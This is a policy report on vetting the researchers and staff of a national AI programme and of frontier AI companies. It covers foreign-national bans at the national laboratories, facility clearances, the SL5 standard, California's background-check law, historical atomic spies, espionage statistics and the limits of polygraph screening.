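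In the transcript of the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources hearing *Research Security Risks Posed by Foreign Nationals from Countries of Risk* (2025), Cotton said the laboratories had 40,000 foreign visitors in the latest year with data, of whom about 8,000 were Chinese or Russian. His letter with Lee lists about 1,900 short visits, 1,300 long research assignments and 2,100 jobs for Chinese nationals alone in fiscal 2025. Chinese nationals also used the laboratories' shared research facilities more than 5,000 times, in person or remotely. One person could appear in several of these categories, and the two sets of figures cover different groups, so they don't show whether numbers are rising or falling.

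The main disagreement emerged at the February 2025 hearing. Paul Dabbar, who had overseen the science laboratories in the first Trump administration, wanted a ban on citizens of hostile countries, with waivers for exceptional cases. He had found that department policy allowed laboratory researchers to work for China at the same time. He also complained that senior officials, who once had to approve Chinese visitors themselves, had, he believed, delegated much of that power to the laboratories. Managers there want talented colleagues and may see little of the intelligence.

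Dabbar also described a Chinese national who used a job at one laboratory to get into an important quantum project at another federal agency. Cotton added that a visitor rejected by one laboratory can apply to another. Both problems could occur under any system of individual vetting that doesn't share its results.

Geraldine Richmond, who held Dabbar's post under President Biden, defended case-by-case decisions. When counterintelligence officers and laboratory leaders disagreed about a person, the case was supposed to come to her, and she said no concerning cases had reached her. That could mean the system worked well, or that laboratories settled doubtful cases in favour of admission before she heard of them. Her evidence on talent was stronger. She said that 88% of the Chinese citizens who graduate in the United States are still there after five years, and 81% after ten.

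Anna Puglisi, a former national counterintelligence officer for East Asia, regarded Chinese theft of research as deliberate state policy and warned that Beijing puts students and scientists in "untenable situations". But she told the senators that shutting out foreign researchers would help China as much as ignoring the problem. She proposed a pre-check that would give faster approval to visitors who accept clear rules.

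### From a partial ban to a wider one

Congress had already adopted part of Dabbar's approach. In June 2024 the Senate Intelligence Committee proposed a ban at every national laboratory on citizens of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba who lacked permanent residence, according to *Congress Poised to Restrict NNSA Labs from Admitting Citizens of Four Countries* (Ambrose, 2024). The version that passed that December dropped Cuba and covered only the nuclear weapons laboratories and related sites (Ambrose, 2024).

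That ban took effect on 15 April 2025. According to PolicyRisk, a waiver requires the energy secretary to tell Congress 30 days in advance, explain why the visit serves national security, and confirm that the visitor will receive no classified information and has no undisclosed military or intelligence ties. Ison testified that the three nuclear weapons laboratories had revoked access for everyone the ban covered except three people with waivers, but he did not say how many had lost access. Richmond had guessed at the hearing that the laboratories might have to dismiss close to a thousand people, but she was speaking from memory.

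The small number of waivers suggests that a ban with exceptions may not remain flexible in practice. Officials have little to gain from requesting a waiver and a lot to lose if the person turns out to be a spy.

Several members of Congress want to extend the ban to all 17 laboratories. The Guarding American Technology from Exploitation (GATE) Act, which Lee and Cotton introduced in March 2025, covers the original five countries and again exempts permanent residents, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit National Laboratories from admitting certain foreign nationals*. In January 2026, eleven Republican senators asked the department to act without waiting for a law (Office of Senator Tom Cotton's *Cotton, Senators to Wright* (2026)). MeriTalk reported that they were particularly worried about the Genesis Mission, a government AI programme.

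By June the sponsors had complained that Democrats blocked the bill in committee (Office of Senator Mike Lee's *Lee, Cotton Sound Alarm on Chinese Thieves in American Labs* (2026)). A House version followed on 13 August, according to AIP's *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2026* (2026). Representative Austin Scott proposed a harsher measure, an amendment that would cut off a laboratory's fiscal 2027 federal funding if it admitted certain visitors from countries of concern to non-public areas (*Prohibition on availability of funds for National Laboratories*).

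The existing rules treat four hypothetical researchers very differently:

| Researcher | Normal clearance | Export-controlled technology | Nuclear weapons laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalised American born in China | Eligible, but family abroad may count against her | No licence needed | Outside the ban |
| Chinese citizen with permanent residence | Ineligible | No licence needed | Outside the ban |
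| British citizen on a work visa | Ineligible, limited access possible | Licence or exception may be necessary | Outside the ban, individual vetting |
| Chinese citizen on a work visa | Ineligible | Licence often necessary, refusal likely for military technology | Barred without a waiver |

### Exclude, vet or separate

The strongest argument for exclusion is the risk of coercion. Vetting can establish that a researcher is honest and has no links to Chinese intelligence, but she may still give in if the police visit her mother. New Kerala's *US Senators Demand Ban on Chinese Citizens at National Labs* (2026) reports that the eleven senators considered vetting insufficient for this reason. A ban is also easy to apply and leaves laboratory managers little room to make exceptions for people they like.

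Coercion works through relatives and has little to do with passports, but all the bans exempt permanent residents and naturalised citizens. Cotton told the Senate committee that he was not talking about either group. Yet their parents may live in the same street in Hangzhou as those of a colleague on a work visa. Extending the bans to them would remove far more people and treat some Americans as suspects because of their birthplace. But exempting them means accepting that individual vetting can deal with family pressure, at least in some cases.

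A ban on Chinese citizens would still exclude fewer researchers than the clearance rule does. About 38% of leading researchers have Chinese first degrees. If half of them are now US citizens or permanent residents, which is only a guess, a ban would exclude about 19% of leading researchers, compared with 40% to 70% under a rule that admits only US citizens. Some of those excluded might take their skills to China. At the hearing, Senator Bill Cassidy recalled a scientist who helped build China's missiles after losing his clearance. He was evidently referring to Qian Xuesen, a rocket engineer at the California Institute of Technology who lost his in 1950 and left for China in 1955.

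Individual vetting would let the programme keep more of these researchers. Ison, speaking for the Department of Energy, argued for stricter controls where the risk is highest and against blanket bans that could harm American science. Just Security likewise argues that contacts and conduct should decide most cases. Individual vetting is fairer than exclusion and probably predicts risk better, since a Chinese citizen who has not been home for ten years may be harder to pressure than an American who visits his parents in Shanghai every spring. But circumstances change after the interview. The researchers under the most pressure also have the strongest reasons to hide it, and American investigators can do little to check what they say about their lives in China.

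Separating the work limits what anyone can give away, whether or not they are under pressure. It also protects against disloyal citizens, whom a nationality rule does not cover. Its weakness is that AI researchers work in small groups and talk constantly. If half the staff were citizens and managers formed five-person teams without regard to nationality, only about 3% of teams (0.5⁵) would consist entirely of citizens. Even if a ban excluded just 19% of staff, only about 35% of teams (0.81⁵) would lose nobody. Separating the work would therefore split most existing teams, and managers would have to rebuild them.

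Restricting access is much more practical for particular assets, such as the model weights, than for a team's daily work. A company can also run weapons-related tests in a separate room with separate staff, but it can't easily exclude half a team from a discussion of why yesterday's training run failed.

The best arrangement for a national AI programme is probably a small core of cleared citizens doing classified work, with individually vetted foreign researchers doing less sensitive work. Chinese nationals could join the second group, but not teams working on the most valuable unreleased methods, because neither vetting nor restricting access within the team offers enough protection for those methods. The programme would lose some good ideas this way, but fewer than if it excluded all foreign researchers or promised them access that the government might withdraw at short notice.

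The choice of site could determine whether the programme can employ Chinese citizens without permanent residence. At Los Alamos or Livermore, the existing ban would bar them even from unclassified work unless they had waivers. At Argonne, near Chicago, or another laboratory outside the nuclear weapons complex, the programme could still employ them, unless Congress passes the GATE Act.

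## Vetting staff who remain in private AI companies

The ban at the nuclear weapons laboratories doesn't apply to private AI companies, which can employ Chinese citizens as long as they follow the export rules. But companies can't check staff of any nationality as thoroughly as the government can. They can't search intelligence files, for example. If researchers in a national programme stayed with their employers, the government could bring the companies into its system for classified contracts, help them with their own vetting, or require vetting by law.

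### Facility clearances

Before a company can hold classified information, it needs a facility clearance, a government decision that the organisation itself is fit to protect secrets. A government agency, or a contractor that already has a clearance, must sponsor the company for work that requires classified access. The company must be American, have a good record of obeying the law, sign a security agreement with the government and declare its foreign owners, debts and income.

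The most senior manager, the security officer and the head of the company's insider-threat programme need personal clearances at the same level as the facility's. The company can formally exclude other directors and executives from classified information instead of having them cleared. A foreign founder could therefore keep a seat on the board but could not run the cleared company. Once cleared, the company must train its staff, report suspicious approaches and changes of ownership, and monitor activity on its classified systems.

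Foreign ownership could make it harder for AI companies to get clearances because they have raised so much money abroad. SoftBank, a Japanese group, owned roughly a tenth of OpenAI at the end of 2025. A foreign stake doesn't rule out a clearance if the company accepts an arrangement that keeps the investor away from secrets.

| Foreign investor's position | Usual arrangement |
|---|---|
| Minority stake, no right to a board seat | The board passes a resolution that bars the investor from classified information |
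| Right to a board seat, but no control | A security control agreement adds cleared American directors from outside the company |
| Control of the company | A special security agreement limits the owner's influence, or cleared Americans take over its voting rights |

Americans control most of the frontier companies, so one of the first two arrangements would probably be enough for them.

DCSA inspects most cleared companies. Its inspectors interview staff, check how the company stores and shares classified material, and look for weaknesses that a foreign intelligence service could exploit. GAO reported in 2018 that inspectors had missed about 60% of cleared facilities in fiscal 2016, and it reported another shortfall in inspections in 2026. Missed inspections would matter more at an AI company than at a shipyard with a stable workforce. If Anthropic's median employee has been there for about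 nine months, more than half of its staff would have joined since the previous inspection even if inspectors came every year.

A facility clearance also leaves most of an AI company's staff unvetted, because it doesn't cover the company's own trade secrets. The company can request clearances only for employees who need them for a government contract, so it can't use the system as a general background check.

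Allied countries have similar limits. In Britain, a contractor with Industry Personnel Security Assurance can sponsor its own employees for vetting instead of going through the department that awarded the contract. In return, the UK government expects it to manage the risks of employing vetted staff as carefully as a department would (*IPSA Policy*, 2021). In Canada, a company security officer who requests screening without a valid need puts their own clearance at risk, according to Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Personnel screening*.

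### What the government has offered

NSPM-11, the White House's June 2026 memorandum, offers help outside the contract system. It directed the secretaries of defence and energy, the director of national intelligence and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) to develop partnerships with "willing" companies within 120 days, by 3 October, to protect the most advanced American AI. "Assisting with personnel vetting" is one of six forms of help that the partnerships "may include". The others are sharing threat intelligence, staging joint mock attacks, doing joint security research, protecting data centres, and giving the kind of technical support that defence contractors receive.

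Under this wording, a company can decline to take part, and an agency can meet the deadline with partnerships that do not involve vetting. The memorandum also creates no new legal powers. An agency could explain to a company's security team how foreign services approach researchers, but it might not be allowed to check every job applicant against its own files and give the company the results.

Public statements up to 8 December mention no vetting partnership. On that day, the NSA said it was working with AI companies because foreign intelligence services were targeting their "models, research, and people" (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*), but it gave no details about checking staff. According to *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (The Straits Times, 2026), the statement appeared to be a response to reports that the agency was considering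 restrictions on cryptography research. It is therefore weak evidence of how far the partnerships have progressed.

The government may also have some influence over vetting through its voluntary framework for testing new models, under which developers give an NSA-led group access to their models for up to 30 days before release. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* reports that the White House intends to keep the framework secret. In August the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part, according to DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026).

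Any terms on insider risk are therefore unknown to the public, and perhaps to the employees they would affect. Secrecy is harder to justify for vetting rules than for model testing methods, which officials have good reason to hide because developers could otherwise prepare for the tests. Employees need to know what could make them lose their jobs, and a company sued over a background check may need to show that the government required it.

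### What companies do now

Frontier companies publish little about how they screen employees. An ordinary American pre-employment check confirms a person's identity, education and past jobs, and searches for criminal records. It rarely includes interviews with neighbours or questions about relatives abroad.

The companies have said more about how they limit the damage a dishonest employee could do. In May 2025 Anthropic announced that two people had to approve access to its model weights, and that it had restricted how fast data could leave the systems holding them. At the time, its security standard was not meant to stop sophisticated insiders.

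Companies have also recruited from the intelligence agencies. OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had directed the NSA, to its board in June 2024, and it advertised for an insider-risk investigator the same year. Former intelligence officers know how foreign services choose and approach their targets, and can teach researchers to recognise an approach. But they lose access to government databases when they leave, and a former colleague still in government who looked up a job applicant as a favour would probably be breaking federal privacy law.

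Current best security practice falls short of SL5, the level meant to stop the most capable states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The institute runs the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that brings together security staff from AI companies, former officials and data-centre operators. The institute expects companies to automate AI research before they reach SL5 without a change of course.

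### The SL5 Standard's five levels

The task force's draft rules, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), are the most detailed public plan for vetting inside AI companies. The aim is for companies to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch to it within six months of deciding to. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed but don't necessarily endorse the whole document.

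The draft puts every job into one of five sensitivity levels. Level 1 covers ordinary corporate access, and level 5 covers "custodians" who handle the weights. Everyone fills in a "Private SF-86", a disclosure form modelled on the government's questionnaire, and the company checks the answers against sources a private employer can lawfully consult. At levels 4 and 5, it also interviews employees and their referees.

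The company repeats the screening every 18 months at level 1, and the interval shortens to 13 months at level 5. It also rescreens anyone who moves to a more sensitive job or whose monitoring raises an alarm. A company of Anthropic's size, with 5,300 people, would have to do about 290 rescreenings a month even if everyone were on the 18-month cycle. New hires would add at least 200 screenings a month if the company grew at the rate Anthropic has since the end of 2024. A commercial screening firm could probably manage that number of record checks, but interviews take much longer, so the company would have a strong incentive to keep few people at levels 4 and 5.

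The table applies the rules to three employees. The draft leaves full definitions of the levels to a separate document, so the researcher's level is an estimate.

| | Office worker | Researcher with access to unreleased models | Engineer able to move model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely level | 1 | 3 or 4 | 5 |
| Initial vetting | Disclosure form and record checks | The same, plus interviews at level 4 | Form, record checks and interviews |
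| Rescreening | Every 18 months | Every 13 to 18 months | Every 13 months |
| Monitoring | Periodic criminal-record checks and account audits | Closer than for the office worker | Intensive monitoring of work on restricted systems |
| Duties | Non-disclosure agreement, acceptance of monitoring | Report foreign contacts, accept limits on second jobs, and at level 4 give notice of travel | All of these, plus special rules for custodians and limits on later jobs |
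| Entry to secure areas | With an escort | With an escort | Without an escort, but never alone |

The office worker would notice little beyond a long form and an occasional record check. The engineer's working life would change much more. To copy a model to a second data centre, she would have to carry or ship it on encrypted storage devices, because the systems that hold the weights would have a physical limit on how much data can leave them. Another authorised person would have to approve the transfer. She could not write code directly on those systems, because all software would need testing and a cryptographic signature before it ran there.

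The two-person rule partly makes up for weak vetting. Suppose a company has 40 custodians and each has a 1% chance of secretly working for a foreign state, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is a spy is 33% (1 − 0.99⁴⁰). If no custodian could trick a colleague into approving a theft, a theft would require at least two spies, and the chance of that is about 6%. The real benefit would be smaller, because a state that had recruited one custodian could use that person to find a second.

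The researcher's case shows a practical problem in the draft. Everyone who uses the protected network, including researchers in a San Francisco office, would have to work in a "Red Zone", a room built to roughly the same standard as a SCIF. Only level 5 staff could enter without an escort, and even level 4 staff would need a custodian beside them throughout. With 800 researchers and 40 custodians, each custodian would have to watch 20 people, leaving no time to look after the weights. The company could raise most of its researchers to level 5, but then the top level would no longer be a small, carefully vetted group.

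The SL5 Task Force may be moving towards a narrower rule. The revised text of its *Personnel Screening* requires vetting for people with unescorted access to "Weight Enclaves", the isolated systems that hold the weights, rather than for everyone on the wider network.

### Private vetting or a government partnership

The revised text offers two ways to vet staff who remain in private companies. In a formal partnership, the government would investigate staff and adjudicate their cases as it does for clearances, and its rules on reinvestigation would apply. The SL5 Task Force considers this the stronger option but warns that it may require new legal authority. Without a partnership, a company can apply the five levels itself, preferably with some information from the government.

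Private and government vetting differ mainly in what investigators can see. A company can find a criminal conviction in court records, confirm a degree and notice an undisclosed directorship. It can't ask the FBI whether an applicant has met a known intelligence officer, and it has no access to tax returns or border records. A recruit carefully prepared by a foreign service could have clean court and credit records. Thiergart and colleagues accept that private vetting is "inherently limited", and they leave open whether it could ever be good enough for SL5.

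They also have not settled how to screen non-citizens or staff in foreign offices to an equivalent standard. A government partnership built on the clearance system might exclude these people. A programme that wanted to keep its foreign researchers would need to use the private path for many of them, with contact-based checks like those in a technology control plan.

Security experts seem to consider vetting useful but not the most urgent task. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) interviewed leaders from industry, government and civil society, then refined the results at a workshop. More than 20 participants scored possible projects for importance and cost-effectiveness. Vetting adapted to sensitive AI work made the list of priorities but was not among the ten most important. A national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage ranked first for importance.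 Vetting was not near the top for cost-effectiveness either, and a public collection of security tools and guidance ranked first there.

Some of the authors have a financial interest in the results. Three work for Irregular, which sells security testing and audits to AI companies and governments, and Irregular staff helped design the interviews and workshop. Another author co-founded a company that makes tools for monitoring AI agents. RAND told independent reviewers about these interests before having them look for bias. None of the disclosed businesses sells staff vetting, so any bias would be more likely to lower vetting's place on the list than to raise it.

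The ranking is also a poor guide to how much vetting matters, because governments have vetted people for decades and the experts may have preferred projects where nobody yet knows what to do. The project ranked second, better sharing of threat information, would fix one of private vetting's main weaknesses if it included warnings about people. Sella Nevo, one of the senior authors, had earlier included personnel security in a proposed national programme to reach SL5, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*.

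### California's rules on background checks

Most frontier companies are based in California, which regulates background checks more strictly than federal law does. Its Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act applies when an employer pays an outside firm for a report on someone's character, reputation or way of life. The employer must first explain the report in a separate document, name the firm and get written consent. If the employee asks for a copy, the employer must normally provide it within three business days of receiving the report. An employee can claim at least $10,000 if the employer or the firm violates their rights under the Act.

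The law would make the SL5 rules slower to apply but wouldn't prevent them. Employers' lawyers generally advise getting new consent for each report, so a company would have to ask again at every rescreening. The firm preparing the report usually can't include convictions more than seven years old. If a neighbour says something damaging, the firm must try to confirm it with someone else who has direct knowledge, unless the neighbour is the best possible source. Referees may also be less frank if they expect the employee to read the report. An employer can commission a report without notice or consent if it already suspects misconduct, but not for routine vetting.

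Other rules restrict what a company may ask:

- **Criminal records.** An employer generally can't ask about convictions until it has made a conditional offer. Before withdrawing the offer, it must consider how the offence relates to the job and give the applicant time to reply.
- **Credit.** Employers can check credit reports only for certain jobs. People with access to valuable trade secrets are on the list, so the researcher and the engineer would probably qualify, but many office workers would not.
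- **Cannabis.** Employers can't ask applicants about past use. Jobs that require a federal background investigation or clearance are exempt.
- **Lie detectors.** Federal law bars most private employers from using them for routine screening, while some government agencies can test contractors' staff.

A "Private SF-86" would therefore have to leave out some questions on the real form. The engineer from Ohio who had recently stopped using cannabis might be refused a clearance, but a Californian company doing its own vetting could not ask him about his past use.

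California does not enforce non-compete agreements, so the limits on level 5 employees' later jobs may also be unenforceable there, though a company could still sue a former custodian who revealed its secrets. Monitoring raises further questions under the state's privacy law, which lets employees see much of the data their employer holds on them, and under an Illinois law that requires written consent before a company collects fingerprints or face scans. Thiergart and colleagues list both as unresolved.

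### Privacy and discrimination

Many employees would object to telling their employer about their debts, relatives and foreign friends. The government asks the same questions, but it can't use the answers to set their bonuses. A company could reduce this problem by having a separate office or an outside firm do the vetting and tell managers only whether someone has passed.

The vetting files would be worth stealing. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management revealed that hackers had taken background-investigation records on 21.5 million people. Similar records at an AI company would show a foreign intelligence service which custodians were in debt and which had parents it could reach. This is a good reason to collect the full form only from people in sensitive jobs, instead of from everyone, as the SL5 draft proposes.

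American courts have allowed intrusive checks when the government requires them. In *NASA v. Nelson* (2011), 28 contractor employees at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory challenged new background checks, which included questions about drug treatment and open-ended questions to referees. Many had worked there for years in low-risk jobs. The Supreme Court ruled against them unanimously, partly because a federal privacy law limited what the government could do with the answers. That law doesn't cover private companies, so the ruling offers less support for checks that a company designs itself.

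Supporters of closer monitoring reply that it can prevent serious harm. INSA (2020), an association of intelligence contractors and professionals, argued that insiders who steal secrets or attack colleagues often show similar warning signs beforehand, and that federal agencies should do much more to spot them. Its members would benefit from such work. Some of the warning signs, such as resentment or a dispute with a manager, are also common among people who never harm anyone, so a company should treat an alert as a reason to look into a case, not as proof of wrongdoing.

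Discrimination may be a more serious legal risk. Federal law forbids employers to treat people worse because of their national origin, and in most cases also protects permanent residents from being passed over in favour of citizens. Exceptions apply when a law, executive order or government contract imposes a security requirement, but a company that decided on its own to keep every employee born in China away from its model weights could not normally rely on them.

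Even under a neutral rule, an engineer from Hangzhou would have to report far more foreign contacts than one from Ohio, and a nervous manager might stop promoting people with long reports. The individual vetting that Just Security recommends would be fair only if the company applied the same test to everyone and recorded its reasons. Employees should also be able to appeal to someone outside their management, as defence contractors' staff can when the government refuses them a clearance.

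### A legal model from nuclear power

Private employers in the American nuclear industry already vet their staff under federal rules. Most workers at nuclear power stations have no security clearance, but federal law requires the operator to fingerprint anyone who will have unescorted access to the important areas, and the FBI checks the prints against its criminal records. The operator also looks into the person's work history, credit, reputation and psychological fitness, and then decides itself whether to grant access. Supervisors watch for changes in behaviour, and staff who are refused access can ask for a review. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets the rules and inspects the operators.

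In Britain, inspectors from the ONR, the nuclear regulator, similarly assess whether operators have effective arrangements for pre-employment screening and national security vetting.

Congress could pass a comparable law for the people who can copy or alter the weights of the most capable models. It would give companies access to FBI records and a much clearer legal basis for checking staff in California, without making the models classified or limiting the jobs to citizens. The government could also check the small number of custodians against intelligence files. This seems a better starting point than NSPM-11's voluntary partnerships, because a company that took vetting seriously would not lose recruits to a rival that didn't.

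Such a law would work less well if it covered everyone who knows valuable training methods, because that much larger group includes many foreign citizens. Neither the company nor the FBI could easily check their lives abroad.

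## Whether vetting stops spies and leaks

A law that let AI companies search FBI records would protect model weights only if such records could reveal a spy. The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent, because at least four people at Los Alamos passed secrets to the Soviet Union and nobody caught any of them before it tested its own bomb in August 1949.

### The atomic spies

Klaus Fuchs joined the German Communist Party as a student and fled to Britain in 1933. A year later the German consul in Bristol told the local police that Fuchs was a communist. MI5 had this report when Rudolf Peierls hired Fuchs for atomic research in 1941, but gave it little weight because it came from the Nazi government. When Fuchs went to America with the British Mission, General Groves accepted Britain's assurance that it had vetted its people. By then Fuchs had been helping Soviet intelligence for about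 two years.

Klaus Fuchs worked at Los Alamos on implosion, which sets off a plutonium bomb by crushing its core with explosives. In June 1945 he gave a courier, Harry Gold, a detailed description of the design. American codebreakers exposed him in 1949 by deciphering wartime Soviet telegrams, and he confessed in January 1950.

Theodore Hall was 18 when he arrived from Harvard in January 1944. The army cleared him, but he had hardly any adult life for investigators to examine. That autumn, while on leave in New York, he offered his knowledge to the Soviet Union because he thought an American monopoly of the bomb would be dangerous. He also described implosion, so Soviet scientists could check Fuchs's account against his. The same telegrams identified him in 1950. The government never charged him, because he didn't confess and officials did not want to reveal in court that they could read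 Soviet messages.

David Greenglass, a machinist, came to Los Alamos in August 1944 as a soldier in the Special Engineer Detachment. He and his wife had belonged to the Young Communist League in New York. Former members or neighbours could have told an investigator this, but the army's checks did not keep him out. Greenglass supplied rough sketches of the moulds for the explosives around the bomb's core. Fuchs led the FBI to Gold, and Gold led it to Greenglass in June 1950.

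Better investigation could have stopped Fuchs and Greenglass, because the relevant facts already existed. It could also have stopped George Koval, a soldier at Oak Ridge who had spent eight years in the Soviet Union and trained with its military intelligence service. No check on Hall's past could have revealed his decision to spy, because he made it months after the army had cleared him.

Excluding everyone with communist ties would have kept Fuchs and Greenglass out of the Manhattan Project, but also Oppenheimer and many others who never spied. A rule that excludes spies can still be a bad one if it also excludes too many loyal people.

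### Americans who spied after 1947

The largest public studies of American spies come from the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center, a Pentagon research group founded after the arrest of John Walker, who had sold navy secrets to the Soviet Union for almost 20 years. Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, used press reports, court papers and books to compare 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences up to 2015, grouped by when their offences began. These figures exclude the atomic spies because Herbig and Wiskoff (2002), in *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001*, had kept wartime cases separate.

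| | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| Held a clearance when they began | 51 | 50 | 37 |
| Money was the only or main motive | 30 | 47 | 25 |
| Loyalty to another country or cause was the only or main motive | 15 | 13 | 24 |
| Received no payment, where known | 19 of 54 | 41 of 68 | 34 of 50 |
| Spied for five years or more | 25 | 19 | 12 |

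Herbig counts 186 cases of "classic" espionage, which usually means giving government secrets to a foreign state. In 134 of them (72%), the spy had already passed vetting and held a clearance at the start. Another 20 people relied on an accomplice's access, and ten used clearances they had held in the past.

Few insiders who steal material seem to have taken the job in order to do so. In *The Resource Exfiltration Project*, Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues (2019) examined 83 people convicted of taking Defense Department material, whether or not they passed it on. In 74 cases they found no evidence that the person had chosen the job in order to steal. But the exceptions can be very damaging. Cuban intelligence recruited Ana Montes before she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency, where she became the top analyst on Cuba and spied for about 17 years.

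Heuer argues in *The Insider Espionage Threat* that a spy needs an opportunity, a motive, a way to overcome moral scruples or fear, and a trigger. The trigger is often a crisis at work or at home, which may come years after the background investigation. Jaros and colleagues found that a setback at work, such as a demotion or a lost clearance, contributed to the decision in 20 of their 83 cases.

They also compared each person's behaviour before arrest with the government's thirteen adjudicative guidelines. All 83 matched at least one, but many of the closest matches described the crime itself, such as keeping secret papers at home. Sixty-four people matched the guideline on foreign influence, 21 matched the one on finances, and 12 matched each of those on alcohol and drugs. The foreign influence guideline is of limited use to an AI programme, because a large share of loyal AI researchers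 would match it too.

Colleagues and friends often had better information than investigators. In 32 of the 83 cases someone noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest, and in 23 of those someone reported it. A quarter of the 83 had told someone uninvolved what they were doing. An AI programme should therefore make it easy for staff to report concerns, and train managers to handle demotions and dismissals carefully.

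### Why data on caught spies mislead

These studies can describe only spies who were caught. Heuer reports that about three-quarters of cleared Americans arrested over a 20-year period had volunteered to spy or joined a friend who volunteered. But volunteers may be easier to catch, because they have to approach a foreign government and the FBI watches embassies. A foreign intelligence service that recruits carefully and pays discreetly could be running agents who never appear in the data. Historians did not publicly identify Oscar Seborer, the fourth known spy at Los Alamos, until 2019.

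Changes in the law and its enforcement also affect the numbers. Wood and Wiskoff (1992), in *Americans Who Spied Against Their Country Since World War II*, warned that a new prosecution policy might explain part of the apparent rise in spying. Herbig's latest group includes more people who leaked information, broke export laws or stole trade secrets than the earlier groups, which partly explains why fewer of its members held clearances.

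Another weakness is the lack of a comparison group. Herbig found that 68 of the 209 spies had trouble with debt before they began spying. To know whether debt predicts spying, researchers would need the rate of debt trouble among cleared people who never spied. If it were also about a third, debt would not help predict who will spy.

The data also understate how well vetting works, because they leave out most of its successes. Officials may reject a foreign agent on other grounds without ever learning that he is a spy, and a dishonest person may not apply at all. In one known success, officials caught Glenn Shriver, an American whom Chinese intelligence had paid to seek a job at the CIA, in 2010 while he was still an applicant. Nobody knows how many similar cases there have been, so the 72% figure doesn't mean that vetting fails 72% of the time.

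### The base-rate problem

Even a good test performs badly at detecting something very rare. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) illustrates this with an example in which 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, all take a polygraph. The polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions.

The example assumes an accuracy index of 0.90, which means that a randomly chosen liar would look more deceptive than a randomly chosen honest person 90% of the time. The Council considered that better than real polygraph screening could achieve. Examiners still have to choose how suspicious a result must be before someone fails.

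| | Sensitive setting | Lenient setting |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Loyal employees who fail for each spy caught | About 200 | About 20 |
| Chance that someone who fails is a spy | 0.5% | 4.9% |

The last row comes from Bayes' rule, which combines the quality of a test with how common the target is:

P(spy | fail) = P(fail | spy) × P(spy) ÷ [P(fail | spy) × P(spy) + P(fail | loyal) × P(loyal)]

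At the sensitive setting, 80% of spies and 16% of loyal employees fail, and one employee in 1,000 is a spy:

(0.8 × 0.001) ÷ (0.8 × 0.001 + 0.16 × 0.999) = 0.005

So 199 out of every 200 people who fail are loyal. The lenient setting fails far fewer loyal people, but it passes eight of the ten spies.

The rarity of spies matters more here than the quality of the test. If half of the 10,000 were guilty, as might be true of criminal suspects, between 83% and 98% of those who failed would be guilty, depending on the setting. The National Research Council calculated that the test flags about 1,000 times as many innocent people for each guilty one when one person in 1,000 is guilty as when half are.

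Los Alamos had at least four spies among roughly 2,000 people, or one in 500, and a national AI programme would be a similarly attractive target. A rate of one in 1,000 is therefore plausible for the programme, though it is probably high for the cleared workforce as a whole. If the programme tested 2,500 people at the sensitive setting and one in 1,000 was a spy, it would expect to catch two spies and flag about 400 loyal employees, many of them researchers it had struggled to recruit.

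The scientific evidence for polygraph screening is also weak. The 57 studies the Council used to estimate accuracy all concerned specific incidents, mostly mock crimes. Screening is harder because the questions are vague and examinees may not be sure whether an honest answer is yes or no. A trained agent might also be able to influence the result. The Council concluded that polygraphs were not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on in screening employees, though it accepted that they might deter some spies and prompt others to confess.

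Polygraphs have a mixed record of catching spies. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two while he was selling secrets to Moscow. Another CIA officer, Harold Nicholson, failed a routine test in October 1995, which led to the investigation that caught him. Two cases are little evidence of how well polygraphs work on average, but they are a reason to treat a failed test as a cue to investigate and a passed one as very little reassurance.

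The Department of Energy considered using the polygraph much less after the Council's review. In September 2003 its deputy secretary recommended cutting the number of people subject to screening from more than 20,000 to about 4,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2003). Only people with regular access to the most sensitive information would still be screened.

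Later research has not overturned the Council's conclusion. The American Polygraph Association, which represents examiners, reviewed published studies in 2011 and put the accuracy of screening-style tests at about 85%. In 2019 the psychologists William Iacono and Gershon Ben-Shakhar examined the newer work and found that its quality had improved little. Even if the association's figure were right, a test that was 85% accurate for both spies and loyal employees would still flag about 1,500 loyal people among the 10,000.

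The same arithmetic applies to background investigations. The government approves about 98% of clearance applications, so it would refuse about 200 of 10,000 applicants. Even if all ten spies were among the 200, the other 190 would not be spies. Refusing them can still be reasonable, because rejected applicants aren't accused of a crime and someone else can often fill the job. These refusals do much more harm when only a few thousand people in the country have the right experience.

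### What continuous vetting can and cannot see

Continuous vetting is meant to catch changes after someone gets a clearance. It automatically searches criminal, terrorism, credit and other financial records, as well as public records and foreign travel information. Agencies can also add their own information. When something new appears, a security officer decides whether it matters and may ask for an investigation.

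The Performance Accountability Council publishes the number of alerts only as a quarterly chart. The chart's scale runs to 180,000, so the busiest quarters have probably brought well over 100,000 alerts. The chart separates alerts about matters someone had already reported from alerts about new ones, but the Council gives no percentage for either. It does say the system keeps producing useful information that officials had not known. The backlog of alerts awaiting investigation tripled in the spring of 2026, which suggests that officials already receive more than they can quickly resolve.

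Most new alerts are likely to concern debts, arrests and similar problems. These are worth knowing about but common among loyal people, so an alert doesn't by itself identify a spy. The Council doesn't report how many spies or leakers the system has found, so the system's value against them is unproven.

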